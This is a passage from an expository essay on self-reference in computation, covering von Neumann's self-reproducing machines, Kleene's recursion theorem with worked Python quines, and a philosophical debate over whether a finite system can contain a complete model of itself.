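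Von Neumann compared the description to genes and the copier to the duplication of genetic material. He added that a real gene probably contains only general cues, not a complete description. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had earlier likened chromosomes to both an architect's plan and a builder's craft. A scientist interviewed by Web of Stories called this a mistake because chromosomes contain only a description of the means of carrying out the plan. He credited von Neumann with clearly distinguishing the means from their description. The stored string in a quine likewise prints nothing until something processes it.

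### How small a self-reproducing machine can be

Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum size can build only simpler machines, but larger ones can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate and that the number would depend on the choice of parts.

In *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, Norton (2026) built a much smaller example from threshold units, switches that turn on when a weighted sum of their inputs is high enough. The constructor is a network of 143 such units, stored as 143 records of 26 bits each. It reads a description from a tape to build a network in the next bank of memory, reads the description again to copy it onto the next tape, and then transfers control to the new network. When the tape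 describes the constructor itself, the new network is an exact copy. Norton proved this for every generation using Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

The figure of 143 does not refute von Neumann's guess, because his parts were girders, muscles and switches floating in a reservoir. Norton's constructor also depends on a larger, fixed network that runs the records and doesn't reproduce, much as a Python quine depends on Python. Norton built a general-purpose computer of 36,080 records in the same system. It reproduces by running a 27-instruction program that builds the new computer from a description and copies the description separately.

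## Kleene's recursion theorem: any program can use its own text

A quine can be adapted to print its own length or recognise its own text. Kleene proved that for any task a program can perform on a text, some program performs that task on its own text. Moschovakis (2010) points out in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene gave the result no heading. He stated and proved it in two lines of a short 1938 paper, and used it on the next page to prove a result about notations for infinite ordinal numbers. Kleene always called it the recursion theorem. The word "second", which distinguishes it from another theorem in Kleene's 1952 book, became common after a 1967 textbook by Hartley Rogers.

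### What the theorem states

Write φ_p(x) for the output of program p on input x, and φ_p(x, y) for its output if it takes two inputs. Kleene's theorem is that for every two-input program p there is a one-input program e such that, for every x,

φ_e(x) ≃ φ_p(e, x).

Program e receives only x as input, while p receives both x and the text of e. The two programs give the same result, so e computes from its own text and x whatever p computes from them. If p never halts on e and x, e never halts on x.

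The program e depends on p but not on x, and many different programs can satisfy the equation for the same p. The logician Leo Harrington often starts a complicated construction by invoking the theorem in words that Moschovakis quotes: "You need a number z̃? You got it!" Here z̃ is another name for e.

The theorem lets a programmer use the instruction "let t be the text of this program" in any program, even if the language has no such command. A fixed routine can turn a program containing this instruction into an ordinary program that does the same thing. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, calls the existence of this routine the constructive form of the theorem.

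### Fixing an input inside a program

The proof relies on an operation that programmers use every day. Suppose that this piece of Python receives x and y as inputs:

```
print(x*y)
```

To fix x at 12, we can put an assignment in front:

```
x=12;print(x*y)
```

The new program needs only y, and prints 12 times y. The s-m-n theorem, which Kleene proved in the same 1938 paper, is that a single routine s can do this to every program. Given the text of p and a value a, it produces the text of a program q = s(p, a) such that, for every y,

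φ_q(y) ≃ φ_p(a, y).

The letter m stands for the number of inputs that s fixes, and n for the number it leaves open. Both are 1 here.

The routine s always halts, even if p doesn't, because s edits the text of p without running it. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, calls s a program specialiser. A more advanced specialiser can also compute in advance whatever depends only on the fixed input. In 1985, a group in Copenhagen used one to generate compilers automatically from interpreters. The recursion theorem needs only the simple kind, which inserts the value and changes nothing else.

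The value that s inserts can be a text, and that text can be the program's own. If p is the multiplication program above, s(p, p) is

```
x='print(x*y)';print(x*y)
```

In Python, multiplying a text by a whole number repeats it, so with y = 2 this prints `print(x*y)print(x*y)`. The program has the text of p, but its own text also includes the assignment at the front. The proof supplies the text of that assignment.

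### The proof

Take any two-input program p.

1. Write a program d that takes inputs x and y, computes the text s(x, x), and then does what p would do with s(x, x) and y. So φ_d(x, y) ≃ φ_p(s(x, x), y).
2. Let e be s(d, d), which is the program d with its own text as its first input.

For every y:

- φ_e(y) ≃ φ_d(d, y), because e is d with its first input fixed as d.
- φ_d(d, y) ≃ φ_p(s(d, d), y), because of how we wrote d.
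- φ_p(s(d, d), y) ≃ φ_p(e, y), because s(d, d) is e.

So φ_e(y) ≃ φ_p(e, y), which is what we wanted.

When e runs, x already holds the text of d. The program then computes s(x, x), which adds the assignment that gives x its value and so produces the text of e. If d had passed x itself to p, p would have received only the text of d, without the assignment. As in the two-part recipe for quines, we finish writing d before we insert its text.

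The 31-character quine from the previous section, `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`, has the same structure. (In the quine, the letter s is the name of the stored string and has nothing to do with the routine s.)

| In the proof | In the quine |
|---|---|
| The task p | `print` |
| The program d, with its first input still open | The template `s=%r;print(s%%s)` |
| The open input of d | The placeholder `%r` |
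| Computing s(x, x) | `s%s`, which fills the template with itself |
| The program e = s(d, d) | The whole quine |

The quine has nothing to match y, because it takes no input.

According to Moschovakis, people have always found the proof too short and tricky, and have tried to explain how anyone could discover it. When students asked Kleene, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem. In *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, Case recalls Kleene saying he had used his theorem to understand von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. This amazed Case, who had used the machine to understand the theorem.

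### Substitution without an interpreter

The proof uses substitution, which puts a text inside a program, and composition, which runs one set of instructions after another. Although d does what p would do, it doesn't need an interpreter to read the text of p, because the programmer has copied p's instructions into d. The theorem therefore also holds in some languages too weak to contain their own interpreters.

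Jones carries out the construction in TINY, a language with no tests or loops, which shows how little it requires. A TINY program can store a constant, copy a value, take a list apart and put one together. The program e first stores the text of d in the variable q. It then runs the instructions of s with q as both inputs and stores the result back in q. Now q holds the whole text of e, and p's instructions can start.

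Moss's *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs* proves the theorem without using even the s-m-n theorem. Moss designed a language called 1#, whose programs and data are both strings of the symbols 1 and #. The instruction `1#` adds a 1 to the end of the first memory register, and `1##` adds a #, so it is easy to write a program that turns any string into instructions for writing that string. For example, the program turns `1#` into `1#1##`.

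A second program, diag, takes a string and outputs the instructions for writing it, followed by the string. Given its own text, diag outputs a two-part quine that first writes the text of diag and then runs diag on it. Moss translates diag into English as "write the instructions to write what you see before it". To prove the recursion theorem, Moss combines diag with the instructions of p and instructions for moving text between registers.

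### A program that prints its own length

We can follow the proof in Python with the task of printing a text's length. The routine s only has to put an assignment before a text, so s(x, x) is `'x=%r;'%x+x`. The first half of this expression produces the assignment, with x in quotation marks, and the second half adds x again without them. For d, we can therefore write

```
t='x=%r;'%x+x;print(len(t))
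```

The first command computes s(x, x) and calls it t, and the second prints the length of t. This text has 27 characters. Applying s to d and d gives e:

```
x="t='x=%r;'%x+x;print(len(t))";t='x=%r;'%x+x;print(len(t))
```

The assignment takes 32 characters, including the semicolon, and d takes the other 27. When e runs, t becomes the text of e, and the program prints 59. This program is longer than the 41-character version in the previous section, but anyone can produce it by following the two steps of the proof. For a different task, we replace `print(len(t))` in d and apply s again.

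A much shorter program also prints its own length:

```
print(8)
```

The program `print(8)` correctly prints its own length in characters, but it never obtains its own text. The number is right by coincidence, since `print(9)` is also eight characters long and prints the wrong length. `print(8)` still satisfies the equation in Kleene's theorem when p is the task of finding a text's length, because the equation concerns only the output and a program can satisfy it without using its own text. The self-copy comes from the theorem's proof, which constructs a program that obtains its own text.

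### A finite set too large to list

Case uses the theorem in *Machine Self-Reference And The Theater Of Consciousness* to find short programs for very large finite sets. Let H be any computable function that has a value for every whole number. H can grow as fast as you like, and Case's example includes a tower of powers of 2. Some program e then decides membership of a finite set with more than H(n) members, where n is the size of e. This means that e correctly answers, for each number, whether it belongs to the set.

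For the proof, let p be a program that takes a program text and a number, computes H of the text's size, and outputs yes if the number is at most that value. The recursion theorem gives a program e that takes a number and does the same with its own text. If e has size n, it outputs yes for 0 through H(n) and no for everything larger, so the set it decides has H(n) + 1 members.

Case measures size in bits, but characters work just as well. With H(n) = 10ⁿ, the recipe for the length program gives

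```
x="t='x=%r;'%x+x;print(int(input())<=10**len(t))";t='x=%r;'%x+x;print(int(input())<=10**len(t))
```

This program has 95 characters. It prints "True" for every whole number from 0 to 10⁹⁵ and "False" for larger ones. A table of the set's members would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which physicists usually estimate at around 10⁸⁰. The table would describe the set literally, whereas the program describes it implicitly.

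Case presents the result as a game in which one player chooses H and the other responds with a program. The second player can always win, and Case concludes that self-knowledge is sometimes an important part of a winning strategy. But in this game the second player could do without it. The program

```
print(int(input())<=10**95)
```

decides the same set in 27 characters. Writing down a number takes far fewer characters than the number itself, so the player can simply choose one that is safely larger than the program's length. (If H sometimes decreases, the player can use its largest value up to that number.) The recursion theorem saves the player from having to check that the number is large enough. Case acknowledges that programs don't need the theorem to compute everything computable, and sees its other main benefit as short proofs and short programs.

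### Rogers's version

Rogers's 1967 textbook popularised a version of the theorem that concerns program transformations. If f is a computable function that turns every program text into a program text, then there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same function. So no such f can change the behaviour of every program.

Here e is a fixed point of f in behaviour, but its text may change. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* uses Rogers's version to derive a self-reproducing program. Let f turn any text into a program that prints that text. Some program e then behaves like f(e), which prints e. So e prints its own text. If e is the 31-character quine, f(e) is this 40-character program:

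```
print("s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)")
```

This program doesn't print itself, but Rogers's version requires only that e and f(e) print the same thing, and they do.

Some fixed points are less useful. Suppose f alters each program to add 1 to its output. If e and f(e) compute the same function, then φ_e(y) ≃ φ_e(y) + 1 for every y. No number equals itself plus 1, so e must run for ever on every input, and f leaves its behaviour unchanged because there is no output to add 1 to.

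Each version follows from the other in an ordinary programming language. To get Rogers's version from Kleene's, let p take inputs x and y, compute the text f(x), and run that text on y. Kleene's theorem gives a program e that does this with its own text as x, so e behaves like f(e). Unlike Kleene's proof, this derivation needs an interpreter, because p has to run a text that doesn't exist until p computes it.

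To derive Kleene's version from Rogers's, start with any p and let f(x) be s(p, x). Rogers's version gives a program e that behaves like s(p, e), so both compute φ_p(e, y) from y. This step needs the routine s, and it can fail in unusual programming systems that lack one. Kavvos reports that in 1980 Greg Riccardi found systems that have the fixed points of Rogers's version but not those of Kleene's. Samuel Moelius later compared the two versions and concluded that Kleene's is more natural and general.

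Kleene's version is also more direct for self-description. It gives a program that can count, copy or compare the symbols of its own text, whereas Rogers's version gives a program that behaves like an altered copy of itself.

### Programs that use one another's texts

The theorem extends to groups of programs, each of which can use the texts of all the others. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) applies this to a regress in computer security. Before a server sends confidential data to another server, it may require proof that the other is running the right code. The other server can send a signed fingerprint of its code, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from the text. The first server then compares this with the expected fingerprint.

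Suppose servers A and B have to check each other. A programmer might write B's fingerprint into A's code and A's into B's. But adding B's fingerprint to A changes A's fingerprint, so the programmer has to correct B. That changes B's fingerprint, which makes A wrong again, and so on without end. Two fingerprints might happen to fit, just as 8 happens to fit in `print(8)`, but searching for them would be hopeless in practice, because fingerprinting procedures are designed to make it extremely hard to find a text with a chosen fingerprint.

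Imamura's solution leaves the fingerprints out of the code. Each program contains its own short label and a block of data, identical in every program, that describes the whole group. To compute program B's fingerprint, program A builds B's text from the block and B's label, then computes the fingerprint from that text. The block doesn't include its own text, since the program inserts a copy of the block when assembling a text, as a quine does with its stored string.

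The proof of the group version, which Imamura credits to the logician Raymond Smullyan, treats the group as a single program with an extra input that selects a member. The ordinary recursion theorem gives this program access to its own text, and the routine s then fixes the extra input at 1, 2 and so on to produce the individual programs.

Imamura wrote tools that do this automatically for Python and for Nix, a language that describes how to build software. In one test with two programs, a template of 0.9 kilobytes produced programs of 3.4 kilobytes each. The fingerprints covered finished system images, so each program had to rebuild the other's image from its text first. That took just under seven seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second to reconstruct the text and fingerprint only that.

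Case used the group version to study reproduction. For any number n, there are n different machines such that each builds the next and the last builds the first. The jellyfish *Aurelia* has a cycle of two, alternating between an attached polyp and a swimming medusa, and some parasites have a cycle of three. Case could not find an organism with a longer cycle and asked why none exist.

### The cost of a self-copy

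James Royer and Case proved that the construction can be fast. In any natural programming system with an efficient way of coding programs, a routine can find e from p in time proportional to the length of p. The program e then runs in time at most proportional to the sum of p's length and p's running time. The length of p matters because e contains p's instructions and has to copy them before starting the task.

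The constant of proportionality can be large. Jones measured Moss's construction in 1# and found that, for a small p, the program took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to copy itself before it read its input. The construction with the routine s took about twice as long. In TINY, the copying time doesn't depend on the text's length, because a single step can copy a pointer to a stored text of any length.

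The program e copies its own text even when p doesn't use the copy. If p ignores the program text and outputs its other input, e just copies its input to its output, but slowly. Guillaume Bonfante, who helped to devise TINY, added a step to the specialiser that deletes instructions whose results are never used, which removed all the unnecessary work in this example.

A program that runs its self-copy can be much slower. For example, p can output 1 if n is 0, and otherwise run the program text it has received on n − 1 and multiply the result by n. The recursion theorem turns this p into a program e that computes the factorial of n (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) by running copies of itself. When Jones and three colleagues tried this in 1989, the running time grew exponentially with n, because the copies ran in interpreters nested up to n levels deep. This is consistent with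 Royer and Case's result, because their estimate includes p's own running time, which here is spent running interpreters.

Jones and his colleagues solved the problem by changing the language. They added a symbol whose value is the text of the running program, and a command that passes a text to the interpreter already in use. Computing n! then took time proportional to n. Like LIST in GW-BASIC, the new symbol gets the text from the interpreter. But every program then has to run under the interpreter, even if it never uses its own text. Jones later described the change as "somewhat inelegant (even hacky)".

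### Programming systems in which the theorem fails

In 1958, the logician Richard Friedberg constructed a numbered list of programs in which exactly one program computes each partial computable function, which is not true of ordinary languages. An interpreter can run any program on the list, given its number. The programs on the list can therefore compute everything that Python programs can, but Kleene's theorem is false for the list.

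To see why, let p take a program number x and an input y, and run program x + 1 on y. If Kleene's theorem held, some program e would run program e + 1 on its own input. Programs e and e + 1 would then compute the same function, which is impossible because no two programs on the list do.

Friedberg's system lacks the routine s, so it has no computable way of fixing an input inside a program. We know s is missing because the list contains a program for every computable function, and the rest of the proof would work if s existed. No routine can translate Python programs into the system either, because we could then fix the input in Python and translate the result. Kavvos calls such systems pathological, and Imamura notes that any reasonable general-purpose language isn't like this. Still, these systems show that the recursion theorem requires more than the ability to compute every computable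 function, because a system must also have some way of building programs out of texts.

There are intermediate systems in which the program e always exists but no routine can find it from p. Case and Moelius (2011) studied what such systems lack by comparing self-reference with control structures, which combine programs into larger ones. If-then-else, for example, chooses between two programs according to a test. According to Case's web page *Machine Self-Reference*, Royer had shown earlier that neither self-reference nor if-then-else can produce the other, but together they can produce every control structure. Royer's result applies when a routine can find e. Case and Moelius proved that if e merely exists, neither if-then-else nor any other control structure that depends only on the behaviour of the programs it combines can complement self-reference in this way.

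## Containing a self-description and producing one

The recursion theorem shows that programs can be written to work on a complete copy of their own text. Two researchers who rely on the theorem seem to disagree about whether such a program also contains a complete model of itself.

### The robot and the mirror

Case accepts the regress argument. He draws a machine M as a box with a model of M inside it, a model of that model inside the first model, and so on. Since the series never ends, M would have to be infinite, and an infinite thing is not a machine. He concludes that no machine can contain a complete model of itself. But a machine can make one outside itself, and he illustrates this with a robot.

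The robot has a transparent front, so its whole mechanism is visible. It faces a mirror and a writing board that can grow as needed. It copies its mechanism from the mirror onto the board piece by piece, correcting for the left-right reversal. It can then use the finished drawing, along with any other data on the board, in whatever computation its builder has chosen. In Kleene's equation φ_e(x) ≃ φ_p(e, x), the robot is e and the builder's computation is p. The drawing is the copy of e that p receives, and the other data are x.

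According to *Machine Self-Reference*, there is no regress because the copy is "projected externally to the robot itself". Ordinary programs have no mirrors, so Case compares them to single-celled organisms. A program can write a copy of its own text outside itself, just as a bacterium makes a second bacterium beside itself.

The mirror and the stored text give different results if someone tampers with the machine. If a mechanic replaces one of the robot's gears, the mirror shows the new gear and the robot draws it. A quine works from its stored string, so if someone adds a space to its working part, the output leaves that space out. The robot's description comes from observing its mechanism, whereas the quine's is accurate only if someone stored the right text.

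Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, make a similar distinction. A self-description is passive if an outside agent supplies it and active if the system obtains it by inspecting itself. They hold that a finite system can contain a passive description of itself but cannot in general obtain an active one, partly because inspecting a system can disturb it and partly because no procedure can always work out a system's rules from its behaviour. The robot is easier to inspect than most machines. It avoids both problems because looking at a gear doesn't turn it and the mechanism is in plain view.

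### A representation inside the system

A physicist describes the same theorem very differently. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, states that a system can represent a complete theory of itself "within this very system". The claim covers deterministic systems that can run any program. The proof derives a self-printing program from Rogers's version of the recursion theorem, using index numbers instead of texts. It gives a number n₀ such that, for every input x,

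φ_n₀(x) = n₀.

Program number n₀ ignores its input and outputs its own number. Svozil calls this number a complete formal representation of the system. Svozil's *Intrinsic Self-representation* (2018) repeats the proof, calls such a representation a "blueprint", and gives von Neumann's self-reproducing machine as an example of a system that contains one.

This doesn't quite contradict Case, though it sounds as if it does, because Svozil and Case use "contain" for different things. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, which Svozil wrote with Calude and two others, takes it for granted that "no finite system can contain itself as a proper part". In that paper, a description is an algorithmic representation, one that a computation can unpack, whereas Case's nested boxes are all spelled out. So Svozil and Case could both accept that a finite machine has no room for a spelled-out copy of itself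 but can hold a text from which to compute one.

They also draw the edge of the machine in different places.

### Where the machine ends

A program made by Finlayson's recipe writes its own text on a tape. That copy is inside the machine if the machine includes the tape, and outside it if the machine is just the rule table. Nothing in the computation determines which definition is right, and engineers and logicians use whichever suits the problem.

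Later in the same talk, Case himself moves the boundary between what is inside the robot and what is outside it. He attaches the mirror and the board to the robot's transparent front and makes the silvering adjustable, so that the robot can control how much it looks at the world and how much at its own mechanism. He says the attached mirror and board are now part of a new robot. A drawing that was outside the old robot is therefore inside the new one.

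Counting the board as part of the robot puts the drawing inside the machine, but it also adds to what the drawing has to represent. The drawing shows the old robot, without the board. A complete model of the new robot would have to include the board and the marks on it. The board is easy to draw, as a rectangle of a certain size and material. The marks are harder because they include the drawing itself. If each mark needs a separate mark to represent it, Royce's series of maps starts again.

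The same happens when a laptop runs program n₀. The output is a number in the laptop's memory. It describes n₀ completely, but it doesn't describe the laptop's processor, its other programs or the rest of its memory. Svozil's claim is therefore true if "the system" means the program, but the proof doesn't support it if "the system" means the whole computer.

In von Neumann's grid, machines and descriptions are made of the same kind of cells, so it is natural to count the description as part of the organism. Pesavento does this in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, which describes the self-reproducing machine as a universal constructor together with its own description and the ability to copy that description.

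We can now return to the premises of the regress argument: that a complete model represents every part of the system (1), that the model is only a part of the system (2), and that each part has its own separate representative (3). A quine violates a different one depending on what we take as the model and what we take as the system:

| Model | System | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The printed copy | The quine's text | 2, because the copy is not part of that text |
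| The printed copy | The computer and its memory | 1, because the copy leaves out most of the computer |
| The stored string | The quine's text | 3, because some characters share a representative |

Case is talking about the first row. The printed copy spells out every character, but it lies outside the text, so the regress argument doesn't apply to it. The second row isn't a counterexample either, because the model is incomplete. Only the third row has a finite thing that contains a complete model of itself.

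### A string that also represents itself

The quine `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)` has 31 characters, of which 16 are the stored string. Under premise 3, a complete model would need at least 31 characters. The string needs only 16 because the program prints some of them twice, once as code and once inside the quotation marks.

The `p` in the stored string represents the `p` in the `print` command outside the quotation marks, because Python copies the letter from the string when it fills in the template. The printed text must also include the stored `p` inside the quotation marks. Python copies the same letter again when it reaches `%r`, so the stored `p` also represents itself.

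The series of marks for York Minster could never repeat, because no two things shared a representative. The series for the letter `p` goes from the command to the stored string and stays there, so no further representations are needed.

The placeholder `%r` may resemble the label "this map", which was no use to a reader in Paris, but the string around it carries the rest of the information. If someone posts the string's 16 characters to Paris with the instruction "treat this as a Python template and fill it with itself", the recipient can write out all 31 characters of the quine without having seen it.

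A map-maker could do something similar in a finite England. The map would need a label reading "the sheet lying here is an exact copy of this one". Someone in Paris with a copy could then work out what all of England looks like, including the area the original covers. The sheet still has to show everything it doesn't cover. If it does so part for part, it needs at least as many parts as the uncovered ground, so it would have to cover at least half the country. Similarly, the quine's string takes up 16 of the program's 31 characters.

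One might object that a thing doesn't describe itself merely by being there. Every stone in England "represents itself" in that sense, and so does Peirce's point on the map. The objection seems stronger against a quine that stores its working part once and executes it. In the 1,035-character version from the comparison of quines, the stored string takes up 1,023 characters.

The objection is right that this part of the work is trivial. But the string also determines the program's other characters, whereas we can learn nothing about York from a stone in England. The triviality also stops the regress. The regress argument rests on the assumption that a model of the model must be something separate, but here it is the same string, read a second time.

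The same idea has a hardware version. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports work by Lee and Thatcher on a machine that starts with no description of itself in its readable memory. When stimulated, some of its circuits write a description of the rest of the machine. Lee and Thatcher showed that these circuits can be simple enough for the machine to infer their structure from that description. The machine then adds their structure to complete the description. Finlayson's working part makes the same kind of inference about the storing part.

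Freitas and Merkle conclude that the infinite regress is "baseless" because a machine can hold part of its description and infer the rest. That is too strong, since the regress is real for any description that has to spell out everything. They also cite Case's remark about the robot in support, but the robot avoids the regress differently, by putting a spelled-out copy on a board outside itself. The inference in Lee and Thatcher's machine is also reliable only if the hidden circuits are of the standard kind. If they were wired differently but still wrote the same description, the machine would infer a false description of itself.

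### Before the program runs

Someone who sides with Case could say that a quine at rest contains no model of itself, only instructions for making one, and that the model exists only after the run. If "model" means a spelled-out copy, this is correct, and no cleverness will change it, because a text can't contain the whole of itself as a smaller part. (The copy need not wait until the end of the run. The program that prints its own length has all 41 of its characters in memory before it prints anything.)

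People usually say that something contains information even if the information isn't spelled out. Most would say that a compressed image file contains a photograph, even though no part of the file looks like a row of pixels until a program unpacks it. By that standard, a quine contains a model of its own text before anyone runs it.

The standard needs a limit, because with the right rule we can recover anything from anything. A rule that listed all 14 characters of the program `print('hello')` would recover it even from a blank sheet of paper. The rule "put `print('` in front and `')` behind" recovers the same program from the word `hello`, but nine of the 14 characters come from the rule, so this hardly shows that the program contains a model of itself.

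The quine's rule is to fill the stored template with itself. The rule adds two quotation marks, and the string determines everything else. Applied to different strings, the same rule produces the source of the program that prints its own length and of the one that recognises its own text, so whatever distinguishes these programs must be in their strings. The quine also contains the rule, in the three characters `s%s`, and carries it out. `print('hello')` has no instruction to restore the surrounding code, so it prints only the word.

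So not every program contains a description of itself in this sense. But the recursion theorem provides, for any program, another program that behaves the same way and does contain one.

### The missing interpreter

The quine's 31 characters don't define `print` or `%`. Their definitions are in the Python interpreter, whose code runs to hundreds of thousands of lines. The 31 characters therefore seem to be a very small part of a complete model of the system that does the printing.

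The reply is to put the interpreter in the program. Suppose a Python interpreter written in machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out directly, is ten million digits long. The recursion theorem also holds for machine code, so there is a machine-code program that contains the whole interpreter and can print its own text, including the interpreter. With the simplest construction, this program is a little over twenty million digits long, because the interpreter appears twice.

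This doesn't start a new regress. The larger program doesn't have to include an interpreter for machine code, because the processor runs machine code without one. In Turing's setting no interpreter was missing, because the machine that Finlayson's recipe produces is a rule table, and the text it writes on the tape lists every rule.

The processor, or whatever makes a Turing machine obey its table, remains outside. The program could partly include it by storing a circuit diagram of the processor, and even the equations for its transistors, as extra text to print. This text would be long but finite. An actual processor would still have to run the program, and it would do so just as well if the diagram were wrong.

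Von Neumann's machine also depends on something outside its description. Every cell in the grid changes state according to one fixed rule, which corresponds to physical law. The description lists the states of the machine's cells but not the rule. Von Neumann could have added the rule to the tape, but the cells follow it whether or not it is written there.

The model is complete as a model of the program text. Premise 1 requires only the parts of the system, and the laws that a processor obeys are not symbols in the text. Every description also depends on something it doesn't supply, as "a million zeros" depends on a reader who knows English. But a model of a particular computer would need much more detail than this one has. A circuit diagram shows how processors of that type are built, not the dust on this one or the charge in each of its transistors at noon.

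*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) also supports Case's side, for whole physical systems. Using a general model of physical interaction, it proves that adding a component to observe or represent a system can't produce a complete representation of the whole system. Svozil also thinks that self-inspection has limits, because a system that measures part of itself generally changes what it measures. In classical physics this disturbance can be made as small as one likes, at least in principle, but in quantum physics it can't, because any measurement exchanges at least one whole quantum. A quine avoids these limits because its programmer has already supplied the string, so it doesn't need to measure anything.

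### Pictures and codes

A defender of the regress might object that Royce was talking about a map, which resembles its country, whereas a string of symbols with a rule for unpacking it is a code.

Royce didn't require much resemblance, however. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, he says that the familiar look of a map is for the user's convenience, and that exact correspondence allows "no limit to the outward diversity of form". He does require a separate mark for every detail, down to the country's indivisible parts, if it has any. Details can include relations between parts. Turing's code for rule tables would meet this requirement, since each letter has its own digit.

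So Royce allows codes, but only literal ones. If we replaced every character of the quine with a code number and tried to store all 31 numbers inside the program, the regress would return at once, though nothing in the program would look like a picture. Pictures can also be implicit. The builder's drawing of the fence is a picture, and Royce's rule excludes it because 10,000 posts share one drawn post. The regress therefore depends on whether two parts of the system may share a representative, not on whether the model is a picture or a code.

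By Royce's definition, the quine is not a perfect map of itself, because its 16 stored characters can't correspond one-to-one to all 31 of the program's characters. It is a mistake to infer "no finite system contains a complete model of itself" from "no finite system contains a perfect map of itself", because that follows only if every complete model has to be a perfect map.

An implicit description can even specify the map that Royce thought would need infinitely many parts. If we know what the uncovered ground of England looks like, and that the mark for a place x kilometres from the southern end is at 300 + x/1000, we can work out what is drawn at any point y on the map except the fixed point. We calculate 1000(y − 300), the place that y represents, and repeat the calculation if that place is also on the map. For instance, the point at 300.3002 represents the one at 300.2, which represents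 uncovered ground 200 km from the southern end. Each step multiplies our distance from the fixed point by 1000, so we eventually leave the map unless we started at the fixed point.

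## Describing the program and describing the whole present state

After a quine has written out its text, the machine's memory also holds that copy. The copy is a complete model of the program text, but a complete model of the machine's present state would have to describe the copy too. For literal descriptions, this brings back the regress, as it did for the marks on the robot's board. An implicit description can avoid the regress in some states, but not in most.

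### The length argument

Textbooks often write a Turing machine's complete configuration as a single string, with the name of the machine's condition inserted just before the scanned symbol. In an example from *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (2017), the string 11q₁011 means that the tape contains 11011 and the machine is in condition q₁, scanning the 0. The tape has five symbols and the description has six. Such a description is always one symbol longer than the tape, so it can never fit on the tape it describes.

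Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, uses a more general form of the argument. He imagines a universe that contains a computer, and writes n for the contents of the computer's memory, w for the state of everything else, and ⟨w, n⟩ for a string that encodes both. If the memory held a complete description of the universe, itself included, we would have

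n = ⟨w, n⟩.

Replacing n on the right with ⟨w, n⟩ gives n = ⟨w, ⟨w, n⟩⟩, then n = ⟨w, ⟨w, ⟨w, n⟩⟩⟩, and so on, which is Royce's series of maps in symbols. We can rule out the equation without following the series. In the codes that Wolpert considers, the string for w and n together is longer than n alone, so n would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible for a finite string.

The same proof works for a single machine if w stands for its program, its position in the computation and any memory that doesn't hold the description. Every literal code meets the condition on length because it uses a separate symbol for each symbol of n and at least one more for w. The only exception is a system in which w has just one possible state. Then there is nothing outside n to record, so n itself can serve as the description of the whole.

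### Archives that contain themselves

The length argument doesn't apply to codes that sometimes make a string shorter. Zip archives use such a code, and some contain themselves. The programmer Russ Cox explains how to make one in *Zip Files All The Way Down* (research!rsc, 2010). Opening his archive, `r.zip`, produces a file identical to the archive.

A zip file is a list of instructions of two kinds. One kind prints the codes that follow it, and the other goes back some distance in the output and copies from there. Here is a simplified example that Cox gives, in which L0 does nothing, L2 prints the next two codes, and R goes back two codes in the output and copies three. (The third code that R copies is the first one it has just added.)

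| Codes in the file | Codes added to the output |
|---|---|
| L0 | none |
| L2 L0 L2 | L0 L2 |
| L0 | none |
| R | L0 L2 L0 |
| L2 R L2 | R L2 |
| R | R L2 R |

Both columns, read from top to bottom, give the same ten codes. Printing alone could not produce this match, since each L2 takes up three codes and prints only two. Copying makes up the difference because each R takes up one code and adds three.

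A real archive also has to include a checksum, a 32-bit number computed from the file inside and used to detect accidental damage. Here the file inside is the archive itself, so the checksum has to be correct for a file that includes that checksum. Cox had a program try the four billion or so possible values until one worked. Van Mello and Audenaert (2024) extended the method to pairs of archives that contain each other in *A Generator for Recursive Zip Files*. They warn that there may be no value that works, so this kind of search lacks the guarantee that the recursion theorem gives.

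A zip archive describes a file, but not the state of the computer that opens it. To describe a whole state, we need a code that can refer to the result of any computation, such as ordinary English.

### A final state that describes itself

Let p be the task of taking a program text t, writing the words "the state in which the following program halts when started on blank memory", writing t after them, and halting. By the recursion theorem, some program e does this with its own text. Suppose we start e on blank memory and wait for it to halt. The phrase it has written then describes the machine's whole state, including the phrase. We can check this in four steps:

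1. The program e halts. It obtains its text in finitely many steps and then writes a finite phrase. If e ran for ever, there would be no final state for the phrase to describe.
2. The phrase describes exactly one state. The machine's rules leave nothing to chance, so every run of e from blank memory ends in the same state.
3. The machine is in that state, since we started e on blank memory and it has just halted.
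4. The phrase is part of that state, because e has written it and hasn't erased it.

We don't need to know how e obtained its text or what rough work it left behind, because the phrase refers to the whole final state, which includes the rough work.

For an example in Python, imagine a simple machine whose state consists only of its program, its named variables and its position in the program. (A real computer running Python keeps much more in memory.) Shortening the words to "the final state of", we can write

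```
s='s=%r;d="the final state of "+s%%s';d="the final state of "+s%s
```

This is the 31-character quine with a different task. It stores its phrase under the name d instead of printing anything. When it halts, the machine is at the end of the program and holds the following texts:

| Part of the state | Contents | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| The program | The whole text above | 65 |
| s | The template between the single quotation marks | 33 |
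| d | The words "the final state of " and the whole program | 84 |
| | **Total** | 182 |

A literal description would need at least 182 characters, plus a few for the names and the position. The phrase in d has only 84, but it describes all 182 because one character in d can represent several in the state. The template, for example, occurs once each in the program, s and d, and the copy in d represents all three, including itself. So premise 3 of the regress argument fails for the machine's entire state, as it did for the quine's text.

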